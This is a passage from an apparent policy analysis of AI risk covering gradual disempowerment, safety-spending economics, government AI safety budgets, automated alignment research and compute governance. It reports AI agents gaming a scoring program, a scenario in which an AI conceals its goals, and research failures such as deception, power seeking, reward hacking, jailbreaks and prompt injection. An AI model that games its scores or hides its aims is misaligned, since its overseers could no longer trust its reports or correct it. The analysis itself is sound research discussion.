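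AI companies' safety tests are also a poor guide to this risk, because testing one model before release cannot show what happens when millions of people and firms delegate to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate catastrophic risk. However, it lists sudden loss of control, but not gradual, alongside weapons and cyberattacks as a basis for the capability tests that leading developers typically run.

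### How growth can hide the loss

People can become richer and less influential at the same time. Suppose an economy starts with the labour and consumption shares that Kulveit and colleagues give for the US. If AI then makes the economy four times as large while people's spending doubles, that spending falls to half its original share of the economy.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 400 |
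| People's spending | 70 | 140 |
| People's spending as a share of the economy | 70% | 35% |
| Wages | 60 | 80 |
| Wages as a share of the economy | 60% | 20% |

The economy is growing very fast, wages are up by a third and people buy twice as much. But companies now earn most of their revenue from sources other than consumers, such as building data centres for one another. People also depend on dividends or state benefits for more than 40% of their spending, whereas wages used to cover most of it.

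The example exaggerates the loss if the data centres eventually produce things that people want. Investment normally pays off through later consumption, and if people own the companies, they can claim the returns. The share of spending therefore matters less than whether people can still decide what the investment is for.

Wages can also be a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. A government that waited for wages to fall would act late. The labour share of income is a better warning sign, and many statistical offices already publish it.

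Take-Off is a better example than Transformation Economy of growth hiding disempowerment. Its economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom, helped by investment and luxury spending, while most people can no longer contribute much through cognitive work and simply approve what AI recommends. In Transformation Economy, unemployment and falling wages reduce consumer demand and cancel almost all the expected gains, so growth does not hide the loss.

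### What researchers have measured

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of people handing decisions to AI, looks at individuals. It used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could give users false beliefs, replace users' own value judgments, or lead users to act against their values. Two of the researchers, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

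Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and when to send them, and a few later regretted sending them.

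Users rated the affected conversations more positively than average, so a company that trains its models to please users might unintentionally encourage this behaviour. Among conversations with user feedback, the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kinds of people who submit feedback may have changed.

These results provide little evidence about whether society is losing control. Someone can make every personal decision independently and still have no influence on an economy that doesn't need their work. Losing a skill also doesn't always make a person less powerful. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

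*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) presents the two effects in its title as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, on the grounds that people who lose the ability and motivation to think for themselves will take part less. This could speed up disempowerment, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on it, because even highly capable people lose bargaining power if a cheaper system does their job equally well.

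Measuring human influence over whole institutions is much harder. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content people still create. For the state, they suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, although many tax codes were hard to understand long before AI.

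Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Influence depends mostly on who decides what to build, which this figure does not measure.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The scale is a conceptual shorthand that nobody has used to measure a real society, and it doesn't specify how influence is divided among people. But it helps distinguish a low score from a permanently low one. A country under a dictator might score low and later recover, whereas disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

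Even in the narrower field of military AI, researchers lack a clear definition of gradual disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework and warns that people might give up authority in small steps before anyone detects them. It suggests studies that follow the same systems over time, which would have to begin before much authority is lost.

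### The dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once that is safe.

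She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for people to keep agency over the future.

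Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, though Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek) reports that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes and thinks deployment may need to slow or stop if it threatens severe job disruption. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build.

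The executives agree more than their quarrel suggests, since they all say they want people in charge and sell systems that do more of people's work. Under the gradual disempowerment argument, people could lose control even if nobody favours a handover. The argument also gives reason to doubt Amodei's distinction, because governing consists largely of tasks such as drafting budgets and assessing benefit claims. If AI does nearly all of these tasks, elected politicians may have little left to decide.

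Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI, told Mills that people in AI safety circles very commonly expect a surrender of agency, though not all welcome it. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Ball gives his team the task of working out how to restructure free society to preserve individual rights and agency. That task makes sense only if existing institutions might not preserve them without restructuring.

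### Would people resist?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues portray people as too passive. He argues that in their accounts, each change reinforces the next and meets no resistance. But workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. The professionals whose jobs AI threatens may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

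He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The EU has strong traditions of worker protection, China's government tightly controls technology, and the US regulates AI lightly, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and with different results in each. People may even react before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by the expectation of superintelligent AI, which could redirect or stop AI development.

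There are signs of such a reaction. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. The UK scenario includes large anti-AI protests and populist parties campaigning against AI, yet people's influence over decisions still erodes.

Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider resistance. They expect competition to displace those who hold out and automated policing to make protest less effective. Their argument also implies that resistance works best early. The Hollywood writers could stop production because studios needed scripts that only they could supply. If AI could write acceptable scripts, studios could keep producing during a strike and save what they would have paid the writers.

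Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that governments can suppress a revolt and entrench the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts them. His criticism therefore weakens the claim that disempowerment is the likely outcome more than the claim that the pressures towards it exist. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own, but they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control in a way that leads to extinction. This is a personal estimate, and Jedlička's objections are a good reason to doubt so high a figure.

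His criticism implies that planners should consider more scenarios, including futures where a backlash restores human influence, where it fails, and where it turns violent. Planners who simply assume that people will push back in time are already assuming collective control.

### Ownership, taxes and votes

An economist might object that people don't need to work to have influence. Retired people own shares and houses, receive pensions and vote, and politicians work hard to please them. If AI made everyone rich enough to retire, people could own the AI companies, tax their profits and elect governments to regulate them.

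Ownership gives people a claim on AI's output, but people who own the wrong assets can still lose wealth and power relative to others. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who had most of the advantages when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose households own half of all wealth, and their half grows by 3% a year while the rest grows by 8%. After 30 years, households would be 2.4 times as rich but own only 19% of the total.

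Households could avoid this by holding shares in the fast-growing companies, perhaps through a public fund, but they would also have to vote those shares. An owner who always follows an AI adviser's recommendation receives the income without making the decisions. Property rights also depend on a state willing to enforce them, and the economists Korinek and Stiglitz have considered the possibility that people become too weak to preserve those rights.

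Governments that are funded by oil instead of taxes can become less accountable to their citizens. Norway earns a great deal from oil but remains a healthy democracy. It was already democratic when it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from. But Norway still taxes its workers and relies on them to run its schools, army and oil industry, and no country has yet shown that democracy can last when the state hardly needs its citizens' work.

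Votes may be the best protection, because an election gives people power whether or not anyone needs their labour. Retired people are weaker evidence for this than they seem, since they live in societies that still depend on other people's work. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI to write laws and to tell them what the law is. Voters could forbid politicians from relying on AI in these ways, and they have the best chance of succeeding while officials and soldiers are still human.

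Every historical case comes from a society that needed human labour, so neither side can test its claim directly and both have to argue by analogy. The economist's objection would become much stronger if labour's share of income fell sharply in several democracies and their laws still followed what voters wanted.

### The proposed measures

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence and also limiting AI's role. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' autonomy in some fields, and stop them from owning assets or taking part in certain markets. Taxes on AI revenue could fund redistribution and subsidise human participation in important sectors. These limits would mean giving up some of AI's benefits, so companies would try to get round them, and countries that adopted them alone might fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard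 them mostly as stopgaps.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest strengthening human influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for an individual's interests. They are unsure that more direct democracy would help, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. A delegate might help someone keep up with an AI-driven negotiation, but people who never checked what it agreed to would have handed over another decision.

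*Gradual Disempowerment* calls for research on how whole societies of people and AI systems can continue to serve human values. It acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. This weakens the case for any single expensive measure, since nobody can say how much disempowerment it would prevent. Cheap measures, such as publishing better statistics on who makes decisions, are easier to justify.

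Income support would prevent poverty and could keep relative disempowerment from becoming absolute, at least while the payments continued. But it would not restore the influence people had because others needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues warn that income support shifts the burden to the state. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work needs their cooperation. If citizens lived on government payments instead, they would depend on the government and could not respond to cuts by withholding taxes or labour.

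Planners who assume collective control have no reason to worry about gradual disempowerment, because they expect voters to hold the government accountable. They may therefore conclude that a generous enough payment solves the problem of lost work.

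## Public funding for safety research

Kulveit and colleagues want research on whole societies of people and AI systems, but most AI safety research concerns individual systems. Alignment researchers look for ways to make an AI system do what people intend, even when its work is too difficult for people to check. Evaluation and monitoring are meant to detect when a system does something unintended, and interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to find out why.

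### Why a government might pay

Companies do much of the safety research, but they have reason to do too little of it. Suppose a project costs £10 million and would save ten AI companies £5 million each. Together they would gain £50 million, but no company would gain enough to justify paying for the project alone. A company that moves staff and chips from capability to safety may also fall behind a rival that doesn't. And much of the benefit goes to people who neither own the companies nor buy from them.

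Governments also need people who can check what companies tell them. Anthropic's first explanation of its July incidents was wrong, and its own researchers found the mistake. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, worries that advanced AI research might soon happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

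These arguments would apply equally to research on batteries or vaccines. Research on controlling AI deserves public money only if it might prevent some harm, and a planner who assumes operators can control their AI expects no such harm.

### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) treats AI much as economists treat road safety, by asking how much people would give up to avoid a chance of dying. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person. During Covid-19, Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP because of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

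Spending may remove only part of a risk, however. Jones assumes a single chance of extinction that arrives after T years. If society spends a share x of its GDP every year until then, the risk falls to

δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−kx))

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and k measures how well the spending works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is 0.5 and T is 10 years. Jones also assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half the removable risk, which makes k about 6.9.

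Society should keep spending until another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. That happens when

e^(kx) = kφδ₀V(1 − x)²

V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption, but Jones reduces this to roughly 120 because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives and because they discount the future slightly. The formula includes the factor (1 − x)² because giving up income hurts more when people have less left.

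In the baseline, kφδ₀V is about 4.2, so the first dollar buys safety worth $4.20. Each further dollar buys less, and the two sides of the equation meet at 15.8% of GDP a year. At that level of spending, the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation counts only people alive today. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
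| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Spending works best in the 80% row, but the best budget is lower than in the baseline because less money does the job.

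In Jones's model, no spending is justified when the risk is below about 0.24%, not just when it is zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. Unlike the simple threshold p > C/(rL), Jones's curve doesn't allow for a cheap measure that works unusually well.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between 0 and 2%. The average justified spending was 8.1% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the simulations. In a third, no spending was justified, typically because the risk was low and spending was ineffective.

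Jones's 1% risk covers both people who misuse AI, for example to design a virus, and AI systems that nobody controls. If each accounts for half, a planner who assumes that operators control their AI would count only 0.5%, and the model would still justify spending 8.3% of GDP. But all of that money would go towards stopping misuse, because the planner would put the risk that alignment research addresses at zero.

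The weakest input to the calculation is how well the spending works. Nobody has tried spending a year's GDP on AI safety, and 15.8% of US GDP is more than $4 trillion a year, which a small research field could not absorb. The calculation supports a large budget more strongly than it supports any particular figure.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes Jones and others for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have. Readers persuaded by this can choose a lower δ₀ and see the result. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even at a risk of around 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year. But they assume that the payment makes AI safe for certain, and funding research cannot guarantee that.

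### What governments spend

One per cent of the UK's GDP is about £30 billion a year. AISI's budget is about 500 times smaller, though it is one of the best-funded bodies of its kind. The UK's science and technology department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, to maintain its current operations.

In October 2026 the government added £120 million to AISI's funding. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported the increase against the background of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. If the money is spread over the four years of the earlier plan, AISI will have an average of £90 million a year. The increase was part of a larger package, which *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) puts at more than £600 million. *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious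 plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) also lists £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for two cyber defence projects and £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies.

AISI tests models for misuse as well as for loss of control, so only part of its budget goes to research on control. Its Alignment Project, which is more specific, announced 60 grants in eight countries in February 2026 from a fund of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Canadian and Australian public bodies, Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders also contributed. The government expected a second round in the summer, but *The Alignment Project*, AISI's site for the project, says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI plans other academic grants.

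The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Roll Call reports that a House committee approved a bill authorising $20 million a year from 2027. The bill's sponsor, Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

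The administration has asked for $28 million for 2027. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* lists the reasons as faster innovation, global adoption of American AI and market dominance. Congress had still not settled the 2027 budgets in November, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes CAISI as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. CAISI may still inform the White House, but its unpublished research gives the public little independent knowledge.

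Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. In 2025, the European Commission sought contractors for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, some of it on loss of control. All these governments spend far more on AI capacity and adoption:

| | Safety body or programme | Capacity and adoption |
|---|---|---|
| UK | £240m over four years, before the 2026 increase | About £1.8bn for the rest of the national AI plan |
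| US | Up to $10m in fiscal 2026 | $2.4bn for the Genesis Mission Consortium |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | C$2bn over five years for computing power |
| EU | About €9m in contracts | €20bn planned for AI "gigafactories" |

The UK figures come from Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, which also mentions a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for research. The Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, appears in Edwards (2026), *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*. The rows cover different periods, and data centres cost more than researchers even when a government cares equally about both. But the UK ratio is about 7 to 1 and the American one is 240 to 1, and accounting can't explain a gap that wide.

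The UK, whose official scenarios include loss of control over AI, also spends more on its AI safety institute than the US or Canada spends on theirs. This is weak evidence that scenarios affect budgets. The government set up the institute around the time of the 2023 summit for which GO-Science prepared its first scenarios, so the same political concern may have led to both the scenarios and the institute.

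Philanthropy matters a great deal when public budgets are this small. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for work on testing what AI systems can do. A $5 million grant would equal half of CAISI's 2026 budget.

Company spending on safety research is harder to establish. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one leading lab's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes capability research and internal use, so the share spent on safety could be large or very small. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over the next four years, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

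### Does money buy safety?

Two studies from August 2026 suggest that the answer depends on whether researchers can measure the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

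Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and submitted the result to a separate scoring program. The program measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method had closed. Agents could see one another's results but not the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark secret from them.

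The best methods also reduced all ten failures on the secret benchmarks and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Afterwards, the models scored somewhat worse at following instructions. The drop was about 10 to 12 points on five of the failures, though it could have been chance because there were so few test questions.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

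In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. So funding can probably bring quick progress on failures that people already know how to score.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score by chance. Each failure also came with a benchmark, but no comparable score exists for whether a very capable system is hiding its aims. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

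In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge which research is worth doing. They collected 92 pairs of safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had a strong preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time, versus an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for a coin toss. The margin of error is about 10 points, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and most other models did no better.

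People also find it hard to choose among research proposals. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed only about 53% of the time. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that they had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, so more careful reviewers might agree more often. But a government that multiplied its research budget would have to choose among many more proposals, and neither people nor models can yet do this reliably.

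*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing safety research to AI agents could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the research. Ordinary mistakes are enough to mislead people when nobody can check the results properly.

### Objections to a larger budget

More money will not help much if there are too few people to spend it on. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) says that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers, in which case extra grants could mostly raise salaries. But the Alignment Project received over 800 applications for its 60 grants (Griffin 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). Many of the rejected applications may have been weak, but the fund could probably have supported more than one in thirteen. Agents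 can also supply some of the labour. In an earlier experiment, 800 hours of automated research cost about $18,000 (Anthropic, *Automated Alignment Researchers*). Senior people who can tell good work from bad take years to train, which is a reason to fund them before the need is obvious.

Safety research can also make AI more capable. Training on human feedback began partly as alignment research, and it helped turn language models into products that millions of people use. Gan models a lab that divides its compute among safety, capability and customers. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving some compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51%. In a milder scenario, it falls from 25% to 14%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan also finds that fixing the safety share in advance has little downside unless safety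 work speeds up capability, in which case a regulator needs to know by how much. A public funder can reduce this effect on capability by favouring tests and monitoring over new training methods, though developers learn from tests as well.

Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay for safety research when AI companies create the risk and have the money. Bengio and others proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. But companies that fund the research directly choose the questions and decide what to publish, and OpenAI's 20% pledge shows how unreliable a voluntary promise can be. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research, so that companies would bear the cost while a public body chose the projects. The Alignment Project, which gets about a fifth of its money from OpenAI, is a voluntary version of this,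 but it depends on companies continuing to give.

### What a planner who assumes control would still fund

The ten failures in Chen and colleagues' study roughly indicate which research would keep its funding. A company wants its chatbot to stop inventing facts, hiding its uncertainty, flattering users, leaking personal data and treating people differently by race or sex, even if it is sure that no AI system will ever resist its operators. In jailbreaks, people trick a system into breaking its rules, and in prompt injection, they hide instructions in the material it reads. Both are security problems with a human attacker. The other three failures are deception, power seeking and reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flawed measure of success. Reward hacking would keep some funding, because programmers don't want software that passes its tests but doesn't work.

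Most of the list therefore remains as research on reliability, security and fairness. Governments already justify much of their spending on these grounds. The UK government calls trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and presents alignment research as a way to remove that barrier, though it also warns that powerful models could become difficult to control.

Building trust in AI is a weaker reason to fund research on control than it sounds, because people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it. In Take-Off, the leading AI conceals its goals and people still approve its recommendations. A ministry that funds safety research only to encourage adoption has no reason to continue once customers are satisfied, and customers wouldn't notice if the AI had hidden goals.

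Some safety methods would keep their funding because they have other uses. Interpretability can help engineers find the cause of an ordinary error, and software that monitors agents can also catch an intruder using a stolen password. Research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, or on whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, has fewer other uses. AISI could keep its specialists in cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the Alignment Project would have to compete for funding with other ways of making people comfortable with AI, such as advertising.

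## Compute governance

Safety research may not produce reliable methods in time. Governments cannot easily monitor what happens inside a company's training run, but they can find out who has the specialised chips it requires. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting advanced AI development, estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips. Data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, can spread around the world at almost no cost.

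*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three ways a government can use computing power to govern AI: it can see who is developing large models, steer chips towards uses it wants, and enforce rules by withholding chips. All three are easier because so few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) trace the supply chain in *How to Catch a GPU*. ASML alone makes the lithography machines that advanced chips require, TSMC makes almost all the processors, and three firms make the fast memory used with them.

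Finding chips after their sale is harder. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it located only 15% in specific buildings.

### Counting operations

Most compute rules start from a number of operations, which a developer can estimate before training begins. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. This gives

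training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was about this size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and this model took 3.6 times that threshold. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, which the model does not reach.

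A regulator can check a developer's reported training compute against its hardware. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about three and a half months to train the model. If the developer kept them busy for a whole year, the regulator should ask what else the developer trained.

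The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a small fraction of the total. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations and the EU's presumption would not apply, although the model would be just as large.

### From reporting to caps

The mildest rule requires developers to tell the government when they train a model using more than a set amount of computation. In the EU, they have two weeks to notify the European Commission. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had a similar rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Developers count the operations themselves, so a government without chip records has to trust their figures. The government also learns only that a large model exists, not whether it is dangerous.

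A stricter rule imposes duties on developers whose models exceed the threshold. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft. The threshold selects models for closer examination, so it can be fairly crude. It misses dangerous models that fall below it, though the Commission can designate such a model individually if it finds out about it.

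Many developers rent their chips, so governments can also make cloud providers check who their customers are and how much compute they use. But providers lose money when they turn customers away, and customers can hide behind shell companies or spread their work over several providers. A US rule from November 2026 pressures providers to check anyway. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries.

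"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100s, which would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. The rule adds up the performance of data centres that are networked to work as one, so a customer could not stay under the threshold simply by splitting a training run between two linked sites. But a provider would have to know that the sites were working together.

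Chip tracking requires less trust in the provider. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already covers more than 100,000 chips, and uses data from servers and the delay in their communications to assess whether the chips are where they should be. The delay limits how far away a chip can be, because no signal can travel faster than light. If a chip answers a trusted server within a third of a millisecond, it must be within about 20 miles, because a signal in optical fibre can make a round trip of only roughly 40 miles in that time. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, since a busy network also causes delays.

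Methods for verifying a chip's location are accurate to about twenty miles at best, according to a research centre cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in mainland China, but not always from one in Singapore. Even a chip in a permitted location may be used by a prohibited customer or to train a prohibited model.

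Under a licensing system, developers need approval before they train a large model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on joining such a system. This would give developers a reason to accept oversight while those chips are scarce. But officials would have to judge a model before it exists, and a developer with enough older chips could train one without approval.

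Verified compute caps are the strictest instrument. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a system in which countries prohibit training above a certain amount of compute, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and let one another check compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compare eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify a cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Two of these four would prohibit the example model, and the other two would allow it with a licence.

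Inspectors can watch declared data centres with cameras, measure their power use and repeat some of the computations to see if the results match. As a last resort, they can have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten think undeclared data centres are the weak point. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips could belong to a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One program that searches satellite images found all the sites in its sample above 10 megawatts and none below.

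That is one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a country could disguise a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### How thresholds erode

A fixed threshold covers less over time because developers find more efficient ways to train. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies both rates to the example model to show how many H100s could train an equally capable model in 90 days.

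| | Falls 3-fold a year | H100s needed | Falls 60-fold a year | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 11,600 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 11,600 |
| After one year | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,900 | 6 × 10²³ | 190 |
| After two years | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | 10²² | 3 |

The compute needed to train such a model falls below the EU's threshold after 14 months at the slow rate and in under four months at the fast rate. Even at the slow rate, training it soon takes too few chips for satellites to find reliably.

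How much falling training costs matter depends on what a compute threshold is for. Anyone has been able to download Llama 3.1 since 2024, so it does little harm if a model of the same ability becomes cheap to train. A rule meant to identify the most capable models of the day could keep its threshold or even raise it, but a rule meant to keep one dangerous ability out of reach has to lower its threshold every year and eventually cover computers that ordinary people own.

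Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, for instance by having it write out more reasoning or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that this could let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations reach a level of ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶. None of the threshold rules it reviewed imposes duties based on this kind of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and compute in use. With equal weights, ten times more compute in use would make up for ten times less in training. A regulator would struggle to apply this measure before release, because users decide later how long a model runs. However, Barnett argues that if dangerous abilities require a great deal of compute in use, only large data centres could supply it,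 and those are the easiest to monitor.

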